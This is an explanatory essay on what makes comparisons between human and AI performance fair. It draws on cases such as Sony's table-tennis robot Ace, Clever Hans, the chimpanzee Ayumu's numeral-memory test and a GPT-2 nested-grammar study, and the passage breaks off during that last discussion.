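# Fair comparison of human and AI capabilities

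## What makes a comparison between humans and AI fair?

Researchers have compared artificial intelligence (AI) with people since the field began, and for decades they mostly used games. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) traces these comparisons from TD-Gammon, an IBM backgammon program that lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by a single point in the early 1990s, through Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, to AlphaGo's 4–1 win over the Go player Lee Sedol in 2016. Evaluators now make similar comparisons in medicine, programming, scientific research and weapons-related biology. Each comparison sets an AI system's score beside a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the task. But people and machines rarely take a test under the same conditions. They differ in what they can see, how fast they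 can act, how much they practised and what tools they had, and any of these differences can decide the result.

### One robot, three claims

Ace is a table-tennis robot from Sony AI, a research division of the Japanese electronics company. In its first published trials, which followed the sport's official rules, Ace won three of five matches against elite players, as Sony AI (2026) reported. It lost to both professionals it met. A year later it was a good deal stronger: Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists matches against eight professionals between February and April 2026, and Ace took at least one match from seven of them, including Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the world in women's singles. (Three of the seven met it only in internal sessions without outside umpires.)

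One could conclude that Ace gets better results than its opponents, that it makes better decisions at the table, or even that it thinks about the game much as a person does. These are separate claims, and strong evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

A claim about results concerns the whole machine as its owner would use it. Ace's cameras are part of the machine, just as a sprinter's legs are part of the sprinter, so there is no reason to take them away. Both sides must have played the same game under the same rules, and the human opponents must have played near their usual level, but little else needs to match.

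*Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, as saying that a superhuman table-tennis machine is easy to build, since it need only suck in the ball and shoot it out too fast to return. Spranger wanted the robot to win at "the level of decision-making and tactics". To test this fairly, the robot and its human opponents need the same information and physical abilities, so that only their choices differ.

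Sony AI matched part of this. It tried to keep the robot's speed and reach comparable to a trained athlete's, and in the 2026 matches Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals did, with less spin than their best shots. The information was another matter. Ace follows the ball through twelve high-speed sensors, and eWeek's *Sony’s Ping-Pong Robot ‘Ace’ Is Beating Elite Human Players* puts its total delay at 20.2 milliseconds, against about 230 for a person. At 20 metres per second a ball covers 40 centimetres in the shorter time and 4.6 metres in the longer, which is more than the length of the table. A human player therefore has to start moving on a guess, while Ace can use measurements of the ball in flight. (Ace has to anticipate a little too, because its arm needs time to travel. Sony AI added a training reward for moving early once stronger opponents left it less time.)

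John Billingsley, who helped start robot table-tennis contests in 1983, complained to O'Brien that a two-eyed human stands little chance against such all-seeing vision. His objection to the claim about decisions is sound, but it is irrelevant to the claim about results. To answer it, Sony AI would have to delay the camera feed by about 200 milliseconds, limit the view to what two eyes at the end of the table receive, and play the matches again.

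*TasteVal* (2026) tests judgement in choosing and interpreting research experiments. It gave human experts and AI systems the same computing budget, the same hours and the same AI model to write the code, and it barred the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. This design suits a claim about decisions, because faster coding would not explain a higher score on either side.

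A claim that a machine thinks as people do needs a different kind of evidence, because very different processes can reach the same score. Relevant evidence includes whether the machine makes the errors people make, learns from a similar amount of practice, and copes when the game changes. Canaan and colleagues point out that spectators expect the world's best Go player to manage on a board of a different size, and that most game-playing programs of the time could not. The spectators mistakenly infer competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is only what a system does on the test. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave this third claim out of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people across ten mental faculties. They score what a system accomplishes and take no position on how it does so.

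### Interfaces, harnesses and the word "superhuman"

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, play the world's best human team at the video game League of Legends. GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI* reproduces his conditions, which cover three things that evaluators of game-playing systems often try to match. The first is the *interface*, the channel through which a player receives information and acts. Grok would watch the monitor through a camera, with no better than normal eyesight, rather than receive a direct data feed from the game. The second is *reaction time*, the delay between an event and the first action that responds to it, which would be no shorter than a human's. The third is click rate, which would be no higher than a human's. This is an *action cap*, a limit on how many actions an agent may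 take, either per unit of time or in total.

A limit of "no faster than human" doesn't specify which humans to use as the standard. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) interpreted it as average human ability, but playing at average speed would put Grok 5 at a disadvantage against world champions.

When a language model works as an agent, its developers surround it with a *harness*, software that supplies its tools, memory, observations and prompts. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with the harness's contribution to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because they picked up a calculator. They would still test the whole system, since that is how people use it, and give the people in the baseline the same tools. Even then, a tool can change what the test measures. If a system can look up historical events on the internet, a test meant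 to measure its memory of them measures how well it searches instead.

*Elicitation* is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts. It can change a score considerably. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a data-science competition in which the coding agent Claude Code did better on most challenges than every set-up that only prompted a model for an answer. A fair comparison also needs an equivalent effort to get the best performance from people. *TasteVal*, for example, paid each of its experts to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting.

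"Superhuman" can mean better than the average person, an expert, the best person alive, or an organised team. A system can meet the first of these standards but not the others. The three coding agents in *AgentDS Technical Report* placed 9th, 10th and 11th among 29 teams, ahead of most teams but well behind the leaders. According to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*, the "elite" opponents of the robot Ace had over ten years' experience and trained about 20 hours a week, but they were not professionals. Miu Hirano, a former world number five who lost to Ace, guessed that it could reach the top ten among women and about 50th among men.

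Charts often obscure the choice of human baseline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) plots a "human baseline" for several benchmarks side by side in one figure. In one row, the baseline is the performance of general physicians working without a search engine, while in two others it is set at 100% on the assumption that people can do the tasks routinely.

### Seven dimensions of fairness

Canaan and colleagues begin from the view, common in sport, that a contest is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. Physical strength, for example, should affect weightlifting but not chess. They then sort the usual complaints about matches between people and machines into seven dimensions.

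| Dimension | What would have to be equal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The information each side receives | A program reads a list of every object's position; a person scrolls around a screen |
| Output | The available actions, and the speed and precision of carrying them out | A program issues a command directly; a person presses keys and aims a mouse |
| Experience | Practice at this game and similar ones | Ace had trained on shots from earlier matches with professionals; its 2026 opponents had never played it |
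| Knowledge | Facts and records that other people compiled | Deep Blue drew on stored openings and endgames, which most human tournaments forbid |
| Compute | Computing power | AlphaGo simulated future positions, as if a human player had spare boards for trying out moves |
| Psychological | Exposure to fear, fatigue and other states | Hirano could not unsettle Ace, which after a mistake "just resets" |
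| Common sense | Background knowledge of the world | A person new to a video game guesses that coins are good and fire is bad |

Organisers of human competitions regulate input and output through weight classes, disability divisions and drug bans, but mostly treat the other five dimensions as part of a player's skill. People praise a grandmaster who remembers more openings or stays calmer under pressure but, as Canaan and colleagues note, complain when a machine has the same advantages.

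Compute is the hardest dimension to define. Measuring it by energy use is difficult because nobody can easily separate the energy a brain spends on the game from the energy it spends keeping the body alive. Counting the positions each side examines heavily favours computers. Money is the one measure with an obvious practical use, since a system that outplays an expert but costs several times the expert's wage will not replace anyone.

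### The essence of the game

Canaan and colleagues borrow an idea from robot football to decide which circumstances should not affect a game. RoboCup, a yearly robotics competition, aims to produce a robot team that beats the human world champions by 2050. In *The Essence of Soccer, Can Robots Play Too?*, Stone, Quinlan and Hester (2010) asked what is essential to football, and so what limits the robots would need for their win to count as a win at football. Without such limits, the robots might win at a different game that only resembles football.

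Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024), in *The human in the loop*, imagine a robot goalkeeper the size and shape of the goal, and a robot attacker that fires the ball from a cannon at the corner. The official rules don't limit a player's size or shape, but neither robot would impress anyone. The 2010 proposal therefore limits robots' speed, strength and precision. It also requires team-mates to differ somewhat in their abilities and lets them communicate only by sounds that people can hear.

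In 2024 Rossi and colleagues called these concerns "rather futuristic", when the fastest motor-driven running humanoid they knew of managed 9 kilometres an hour. *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match* (Gil, 2026) reports that in August 2026 two robots in Beijing ran 100 metres in less than Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds. Stone is now chief scientist at Sony AI, and Spranger insists, for the same reason, that Ace should win by "actually playing the game".

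Chess and Go needed no such limits. Choosing the move was the whole contest, so a computer could use any means to do it. Appealing to a game's essence works well when players already agree on what the game is about. Sometimes they disagree, as players do about online games that sell advantages for money, and a medical diagnosis or a piece of software has no such essence. In such cases, the evaluator has to say what the comparison is meant to establish.

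### Can a contest be completely fair?

Canaan and colleagues think not. Set out as premises, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A contest is completely fair only if neither side gains from a difference that should not affect the outcome.
2. Between a person and a machine, differences on all seven dimensions are of that kind.
3. Several of the dimensions reach into the body and the past. They take in fatigue and fear, the blind spot of the retina, and years at school.
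4. A machine equal to a person on every dimension would therefore be equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human with a full history of human experiences.
5. No AI system is equivalent to such a human, so no contest between a person and an AI system is completely fair.

Neither compensating the human player nor restricting the machine solves the problem of making a match fair. If the organisers keep adding aids such as notes, opening tables and spare boards, the person eventually just relays moves from the same program that is playing on the other side. Forbidding the machine anything that looks like mere calculation would rule out every machine win, because all of a computer's play comes down to calculation.

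Premise 2 is the weak one, because whether a difference should affect the outcome depends on what one wants to conclude from it. Canaan and colleagues partly concede this when they discuss Go. AlphaGo needed a person to place its stones, but they say a camera and a robotic arm would hardly have made it a better Go player or the match fairer. The missing arm doesn't affect who chooses better moves, whereas a head start of 200 milliseconds plainly matters in table tennis. A comparison meant to support a specific claim therefore only needs to match the conditions that bear on that claim. The argument still applies in full to its main target, the conclusion that a machine has human-level intelligence in general, because almost any difference might matter there.

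Some relevant conditions will still be unequal. Nobody knows how to make a program nervous, and adding random errors at tense moments would defeat the purpose of building a strong player. It therefore matters which side the inequality favours. An advantage casts doubt on a win by the side that had it, but it can't explain that side's loss. Ace, for example, lost to both professionals in its first trials despite the advantage of having all its cameras running. Readers can only take such advantages into account if they know what differed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state any differences between the AI's test and the human one.

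Canaan and colleagues do not dismiss unequal contests. They observe that after a system reaches a milestone under generous conditions, later research usually reaches it with less human expertise, less practice or slower reactions. For instance, DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar could view the whole map at once when it first beat professionals, but not in its later live show match.

### Advantages that outlast the test

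Their other concession matters more in practice. Acting extremely fast, or having access to more information than a person could take in, may be unfair in a game but exactly what an employer wants from a machine. For a claim about results, the question is therefore whether each advantage would still exist outside the test.

A system can beat people on a benchmark without being better than they are at the skill the benchmark is named for, such as reading comprehension. Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, describes a system that recognised malignant skin cancers in photographs partly by the presence of a ruler, which appeared less often in photographs of harmless growths. Relying on the ruler raised the system's score on those photographs but would not help it diagnose a patient. Mitchell also warns of contamination, where a test's questions and answers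 appear in the system's training data.

Test conditions can also distort human performance. A doctor without a search engine, for example, is working under exam conditions. The professionals who faced Ace in 2026 were all playing it for the first time, and Hirano, who was used to reading an opponent's mood, could not read Ace's. With a season of practice, they might find weaknesses. One group of players apparently did so with OpenAI's Dota 2 program, beating it ten times in a row when OpenAI opened it to the public.

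An advantage in speed usually does carry over to real work. Burnell and colleagues note that a self-driving car has to identify a hazard quickly as well as correctly, and that a system that fixes a software bug in a minute is worth more than one that takes six hours. An advantage in the number of attempts is harder to classify. *ALE-Bench* (2025), which compared models with people in programming contests, found that the models typically did better in short contests than in long ones, probably because a model can generate and test many approaches in the time a person explores a few. That advantage remains in any job where a computer can check each attempt quickly, and mostly disappears where each attempt takes a week in a laboratory. The advantage of Ace's sensors also depends on the setting. A factory can mount cameras around a workbench, but a robot that cooks in someone's kitchen will probably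 have to carry its own.

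## What did psychologists learn from comparing humans with other animals?

Comparative psychologists, who study how minds differ between species, have worked with unequal test conditions for more than a century. They can't explain a task to a goldfish or ask a rat to concentrate, and nobody knows how hungry a fish has to be to want food as much as a rat does. They developed many of their methods in response to particular mistakes.

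### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. Hans could answer strangers even when von Osten was away.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran some trials in which the questioner did not know the answer, and others in which Hans wore blinkers and could not see the questioner. Hans was right about 90% of the time when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, but less than 10% of the time when the questioner did not know it. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and straightened up when the count reached the right number. Hans tapped while they leaned and stopped when they straightened. The questioners didn't know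 they were doing this, and Pfungst found it hard to stop doing it himself even after he knew. Psychologists still call success through an unintended cue a Clever Hans effect, and they guard against it by using testers who don't know the right answer.

C. Lloyd Morgan, a British psychologist, had proposed a broader rule of caution in 1894. Some of his contemporaries credited animals with human-like reasoning based on anecdotes. George Romanes, for example, thought that cats that opened doors understood how latches worked. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him push his head between the railings in one place after another until he happened to lift the latch, and Tony took weeks to drop the useless movements. A passer-by who hadn't seen him learn might have concluded that he understood the latch.

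Morgan's canon is the rule that psychologists should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if they can fairly explain it by "processes which stand lower on the scale of psychological evolution and development". Buckner writes in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* that these lower processes are usually reflexes, instincts and simple associations, and that researchers apply the rule by looking for a problem that none of them could solve.

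The canon makes researchers less likely to overestimate an animal's mental abilities but more likely to underestimate them. Researchers also tend to apply it only to the animal, although people follow cues and habits too. An experimenter who forgets this compares the animal with an idealised human, an error that Buckner calls anthropofabulation.

### Bitterman's control by systematic variation

An animal can also fail for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. In the 1960s the American psychologist M. E. Bitterman compared rats and fish on reversal learning. In this task, the animal learns which of two options brings food, and the experimenter then switches the food to the other option, repeating this many times as the animal learns each new location. Rats made fewer mistakes with each reversal, but the fish in Bitterman's early experiments did not.

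This looks like a difference in the ability to learn, but the fish might simply have been less hungry. One could try to make both animals equally hungry, but there is no common scale on which to do it. A day without food is a serious matter for a rat and a trivial one for a goldfish. Bitterman's alternative, which he called control by systematic variation, works like this:

1. Measure a difference between two species under one set of conditions.
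2. Name a condition, such as hunger, that might explain it.
3. Work out what that explanation predicts. If hunger is responsible, there must be some level of hunger at which fish improve as rats do.
4. Test fish at many levels, from barely hungry to very hungry.
5. If the fish improve at any level, hunger may explain the difference. If they improve at none, reject hunger as the explanation and test the next candidate, such as the size of the reward or the effort of responding.

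The experimenter doesn't need to know which level of hunger in a fish matches a given level in a rat, as long as the range of levels tested is wide enough to include it.

The method has two weaknesses. First, conditions can interact, so fish might improve only when they are very hungry and the reward is also large. Testing every combination of five conditions at four levels each would take 4⁵ = 1,024 experiments. Second, a negative result covers only the conditions that experimenters thought to try. For example, later experimenters, including some in Bitterman's own laboratory, found that goldfish did improve over successive reversals under different training arrangements.

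### Macphail's null hypothesis

Results like these led the British psychologist Euan Macphail to the radical null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. His *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982) reviewed decades of experiments on fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated a difference among them, either of degree or of kind. When one species does worse than another, he argued, researchers should attribute the gap to context (the animals' senses, movements and motivation) until somebody shows otherwise. He made an exception for humans, whose intelligence he thought language had set apart.

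Critics objected that nobody could refute this hypothesis, since its defender can always suggest one more contextual factor. They also pointed out that two species can reach the same score by different routes, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. And they asked why equality should be the default when vertebrate brains vary so much in size and structure and each species has evolved to solve its own problems. For example, one might expect birds that hide thousands of seeds to have better spatial memory than birds that hide none. Macphail and Johan Bolhuis replied in a 2001 paper that the evidence for such specialised memories was much weaker than most people supposed.

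The null hypothesis is hard to believe as a factual claim about all vertebrates. It is more useful as a rule about the burden of proof, if that burden can shift. Someone who attributes a gap to context should have to name the factor responsible, so that others can vary it. If the gap remains after researchers have varied the plausible factors over a wide range, a difference in ability becomes the better explanation.

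### Ayumu and the briefly shown numerals

In 2007, Inoue and Matsuzawa reported a comparison that favoured the animal, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*. At Kyoto University, they studied three chimpanzee mothers and their young, that had all learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. The young chimpanzees had started learning at age four.

In the main test, five numerals such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 appeared at random places on the screen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. White squares then covered them, and the subject had to touch the squares in numerical order. A subject who guessed would succeed once in 120 trials on average. The shortest exposure leaves almost no time to move the eyes, so a subject who succeeds at it has to take in the whole screen at a glance.

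Ayumu, the best of the young chimpanzees, got about 79% of trials right at 210 milliseconds and did about as well at the longer exposures. Nine university students took the same test and, according to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*, averaged about 80% at the longest exposure but only about 40% at the shortest. Ayumu's mother, Ai, scored below the students' average. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have better working memory for numerals than human adults, and described the conditions as "exactly identical".

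The chimpanzees and students had the same screen, exposures and scoring, but the chimpanzees had more practice. Each chimpanzee did ten sessions of 50 trials after long training with numerals, while each student did one session. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let two people practise the task, and their accuracy came to match that of the chimpanzee Ayumu. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two more people. Terhune, Rothen and Cohen Kadosh (2013), in *Correcting misconceptions about synaesthesia*, report that this training was the same as Ayumu's and that the two people's final scores on the hardest version were 93% and 97%.

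| Who took the test | Practice | Correct, five numerals at 210 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Ayumu | Long training, then ten sessions | About 79% |
| Nine students | None before a single session | About 40% |
| Two people trained by Silberberg and Kearns | Repeated practice | About the same as Ayumu |
| Two people trained by Cook and Wilson | Same training as Ayumu, according to Terhune and colleagues | 93% and 97% |

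Four people are too few to show how practice affects the average adult, but they are enough to refute the claim that adult humans lack the ability, since even one person who can do it would refute that claim.

How much practice people need is less clear. Cook and Wilson (2010), in a letter to *Science* titled *In Practice, Chimp Memory Study Flawed*, call the training that Silberberg and Kearns's volunteers had "very moderate". Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, call the same training extensive. They put a version of the task online, and about 170 people played some 16,500 trials in total. The share of numerals players got right was about 11 percentage points higher for every thousand trials they had already completed. Some of that may be self-selection, since people who are good at a game tend to keep playing it.

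Sixty-six of the players came within 5% of Ayumu's score on five numerals at 210 milliseconds or less. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Roberts and Quillinan selected these players for getting more than 75% of their five-numeral trials right. The numerals in their game also always ran consecutively from 1, which made it easier than the original.

The people fell well behind with more numerals. In other reports, Ayumu got about 80% right with eight numerals, whereas the best online player at nine got 18% right over 174 trials. Matsuzawa (2021), in *Primate Memory*, bases his defence on this harder version. He reports that people improved when his team let them repeat the test many times, but that none has ever matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals. He may be right, but this claim is narrower than the one from 2007. In Bitterman's terms, researchers varied practice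 for the five-numeral task and the gap disappeared. They haven't yet shown that they varied it widely enough for nine numerals. The most persistent online player completed 3,382 trials, while Ayumu had worked with numerals for years.

Inoue and Matsuzawa also chose the representatives of each species differently. They compared the best young chimpanzee and the best mother with a group of students who had not been selected for memory. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2021) found the same fault in a later experiment, in which chimpanzees had to take food from a set of boxes without reopening an empty one. When the experimenters shuffled the boxes between choices, only one chimpanzee, Kofi, reached the six-box stage. He opened 5.67 boxes on average before a mistake, against 4.0 for seven-year-old children, and the experimenters cited this as evidence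 of remarkable memory in chimpanzees. Read and colleagues estimate that the other chimpanzees would have averaged 3.36, which is below the children's average.

Read and colleagues also doubt that Ayumu's task measures working memory, which means holding information in mind while using it. Ayumu might be reading the positions off a visual image that lingers after the numerals disappear, and the white squares may not erase that image. Matsuzawa describes an incident that counts against this explanation. A noise distracted Ayumu mid-trial, and after about ten seconds he turned back to the screen and touched the squares in the right order. An ordinary after-effect of the flash should have faded by then. But this was a single unplanned event, and testing both species with delays of different lengths would settle the matter.

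It can also be unclear how much a subject must remember to answer correctly. In an earlier version of the task, the numerals stayed visible until the subject touched the lowest one. Ai got 65% of 20 trials right with five numerals, and the researchers credited her with a memory for five items. Read and colleagues point out that she touched the first numeral while she could still see it, and that the last square was the only one left. She therefore had to remember only three positions. If she remembered two and guessed between the final two squares, she would be right half the time, and 65% of 20 trials is not reliably different from 50%.

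The 2007 claim still spread widely. A year after Silberberg and Kearns published their correction, a news story in *Science* repeated the claim as fact, and Cook's letter responded to that story. In 2012 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed that Ayumu had synaesthesia and saw the numerals in colour, which might have made them easier to remember. Terhune and colleagues found little support for this, and added that Ayumu's performance needed no extraordinary explanation because trained people had outscored him.

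### Apes and two-year-olds

Researchers could equalise practice fairly easily once they noticed the difference, but a whole upbringing is much harder to equalise. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and colleagues published a large set of tests on 105 German two-year-olds, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and a smaller group of orangutans. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on physical problems, such as using a tool, but much better on social ones, such as learning a solution by watching someone. The researchers concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people.

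The primatologist Christophe Boesch had argued the same year that experiments of this kind test the two species under very different conditions. De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, applied this criticism to Herrmann's study. They were especially concerned about the experimenter's species, because a social test depends on the relation between tester and subject. They also suspected that parents might unintentionally cue their children, as von Osten did with Hans. The table below combines the mismatches they listed with others that critics have alleged in this or similar studies.

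| Condition | Children | Apes |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | Own species | Another species |
| Company | On or beside a parent | Alone |
| Barrier | None | Confined, in some studies behind Plexiglas |
| Instructions | Spoken | None |
| Materials | Familiar from their culture | Often artificial and unfamiliar |
| Rearing | Family homes, among people who talk and point | Zoos, laboratories and sanctuaries |
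| Age | About two and a half | Mostly adult |

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2010), in *BIZARRE chimpanzees do not represent “the chimpanzee”*, focused on rearing. BIZARRE stands for barren, institutional, zoo and other rare rearing environments. In a later critique, they argued that comparing Western children with apes raised in institutions confuses the effects of species with those of upbringing. NPR (2017) introduced that critique by recalling Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man*, which attacked intelligence researchers for treating the effects of different environments as inborn differences between human groups.

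Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and their co-authors answered de Waal's group in the same issue of *Science*. Their main argument was that isolation, confinement and the lack of spoken instructions couldn't explain why the apes fell behind only on the social tests, because the same conditions applied to the physical tests, where the apes did as well as the children. They also had several replies to the objection that the experimenters were human. Where possible, they had chosen social tasks on which earlier research had found that apes did about as well with a human partner as with another ape. The only study to compare human and ape demonstrators directly had found no difference. Herrmann's group had also measured how comfortable each subject was with strangers, and the children were shyer than the apes. Boesch himself had concluded from his survey that using a human experimenter did not seem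 to account for the children's advantage.

This defence deals well with shyness and with the experimenter's species. The argument from the pattern of results is weaker, because it assumes that each mismatch affects both kinds of test equally. An ape looking for hidden food can largely ignore the tester, but in a test of whether it follows a pointing finger, it has to interpret the tester's behaviour. An ape that grew up without people pointing things out to it could therefore do badly on that test and well on the rest.

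Researchers can check this by comparing apes raised in different ways. In 2011 Jamie Russell, William Hopkins and colleagues gave social and physical tests to two groups of apes. One group had a standard zoo or laboratory upbringing, and the other was raised by people who communicated with them constantly. The second group did better, especially on communication, and its scores were close to those Herrmann's team had reported for children. The samples were small because few apes have been raised this way, but the result makes it hard to attribute all of the 2007 gap between apes and children to species.

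The children's age also affects the comparison. Read and colleagues describe a later study by Victoria Wobber's team, which tested 48 children and 49 apes, all between two and four years old. The children did better on the social tests at every age. On the physical tests, the two groups did equally well at two, but the children did better after that. So Herrmann's team found that children and apes were equal on physical problems partly because the children were two and a half. Older children would probably have beaten the apes on both kinds of problem.

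By 2011 the two sides disagreed less. Tomasello and Call (2011), in *Methodological challenges in the study of primate cognition*, accepted that captive groups of the same species are not always comparable, and that results from them may not hold for wild animals. They proposed that researchers put their data and video recordings in shared archives, so that others could check the procedures and eventually pool the results.

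### Working rules

Researchers who compare species can take these rules from the cases above:

1. Use testers who don't know the right answer. If anyone suspects a cue, remove it and test again.
2. Before crediting a success to reasoning, look for a simpler process that would produce the same score, and do this for the human subjects too.
3. If a condition can't be made equal, vary it over a wide range in the group that did worse, and see whether the gap closes.
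4. Count practice in trials for both sides, including any training before the scored sessions.
5. Compare averages with averages, or the best with the best.
6. Use several kinds of task, and ask whether each mismatch would affect all of them equally.
7. Describe the subjects' age and upbringing, and don't extend the conclusion to the whole species without testing groups that grew up differently.

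## How do those lessons carry over to AI systems?

A machine, like an animal, can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the test stops it from showing that ability. Psychologists who study infants and animals routinely check whether the test caused a failure. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers who compare people with machines almost never check this, and described three ways to do so.

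### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between performance, what a system does on a test, and competence, its underlying ability. Firestone describes competence as a kind of knowledge. Native English speakers occasionally say "swimmed", and they lose track of sentences with too many nested clauses. They know the grammar but slip up or run out of working memory. Firestone calls such obstacles performance constraints. An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the competence itself.

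To find out which problem a subject has, psychologists remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When experimenters showed them a puppet show instead, they stared longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they do expect unsupported things to fall. Sometimes the subject still fails after the obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees don't have the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax. One chimpanzee is a small sample, but the result made it harder to blame the vocal tract for chimpanzees' failure to learn language.

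Some readers will object to saying that a machine has "knowledge". *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2025) avoids the word by defining competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Performance is then how close the system's behaviour comes to that standard in the actual test.

### Three ways to make a comparison "species-fair"

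Firestone's examples all come from image recognition and use convolutional neural networks, the usual programs for that task in the 2010s. Those networks are now old, but the methods don't depend on them.

One method is to give the machine the same limits that people have. A network reads an image file directly, while a person sees the image on a screen and through an eye that blurs fine detail. This matters because researchers had found that they could make a network mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice, and many took this as proof that networks and people process images in very different ways. Some of the changes are too small to show up on an ordinary screen. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and then looked for changes that would still make them call a cat a dog. The changes that worked gave the cat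 visibly doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog, so at least part of the original difference between networks and people came from the eye.

Experimenters can also give people the same limits as the machine. Networks confidently labelled certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would describe the same picture as striped bars on a swirling background, but the network had to pick from a fixed list of labels that included no such description. When Zhou and Firestone gave people labels from that list, people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. The result is modest, since agreement above chance can still be far from full agreement, but it makes the network's answers look less bizarre.

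The last method is to give each side a task suited to it, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and adults with money. Ullman and colleagues showed people and networks small patches cut from photographs. People's accuracy at recognising the object fell sharply once the patch shrank past a critical size, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. Ullman's team concluded that human vision relies on indivisible features that networks don't use. But they chose the patches from experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches from experiments on the network instead, its accuracy fell just as sharply, although people and networks still relied on different parts of the picture.

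This last method gives experimenters the most freedom, which they could misuse by picking a task that favors one side. Funke's version is convincing because it applied the same kind of selection to the network that Ullman had applied to people.

All three methods are useful for assessing claims about competence or about how similar two systems are, but they matter much less for claims about results. A self-driving car that misreads a stop sign because of a sticker is dangerous whether or not a person under the same constraints would make the same mistake.

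### Overrated people and underrated machines

Fair conditions don't help if the experimenter has the wrong idea of what people can do. Buckner uses the word *anthropofabulation* for scoring others against an idealised human. It combines defining an ability by the particular way humans show it with exaggerating how well humans do. Buckner finds it in three common complaints about neural networks.

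The first complaint is that networks need far too much data. AlphaGo trained on 160,000 recorded human games and over 100 million games against itself, whereas Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Critics add that a child can learn to recognise a new toy from a single example. Buckner disagrees, estimating that ten minutes with a toy gives the child tens of thousands of training examples. Human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 distinct images a second, which makes 6,000 to 7,200 views from changing angles in that time, and he also counts the brain's replay of experiences during sleep.

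This reply is more convincing for learning about toys than for learning Go. Lee's brain would have had to replay each of his games 2,000 times to match the number of games AlphaGo trained on. Anyone who counts a brain's replays should also count a network's repeated passes through its training images.

Critics also complain about the mislabelled patterns, but Buckner suspects that they are comparing a network's snap judgement of what a picture looks like with a person's considered judgement of what it is. Their remaining complaint is that nobody can see why a network decided as it did, but people often misjudge the causes of their own decisions, so they are a poor model of transparency. That is a fair point about the comparison, though it doesn't help an engineer find out why a network failed.

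Millière and Rathkopf take up the same problem for language models. They accept that people are often too quick to see human qualities in a chatbot, but they think researchers have overcorrected and now make two errors. *Auxiliary oversight* is assuming that a model that fails a test of some ability must lack that ability. *Mechanistic chauvinism* is dismissing a model's success because it didn't reach the answer the way a person would. A model with a general method for adding would be competent at addition even if no person adds that way, whereas a model that had only memorised a giant table of sums would not, because it would fail on any sum outside the table.

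The second of these is an error only for some claims, because a difference in method is evidence against the claim that a model thinks as people do.

### The nested-grammar experiment

A dispute about grammar shows how much auxiliary oversight can matter. In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one subject and verb (man, holds) sit inside another pair (keys, are). Linguists treat this kind of nesting as a hallmark of human language.

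Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave each model a sentence up to a verb, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets", and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct form, "holds", than to the wrong one, "hold". The models made almost no errors on this inner verb when the sentence had no phrase like "near the cabinets". With such a phrase, all four did worse than chance when the inner subject ("man") was singular and the nouns on either side of it ("keys" and "cabinets") were plural.

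The human results came from an earlier experiment by Lakretz and other co-authors, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Its participants also found the inner verb harder, but they stayed above chance. They were native Italian speakers reading Italian, so the humans and the models were tested in different languages.

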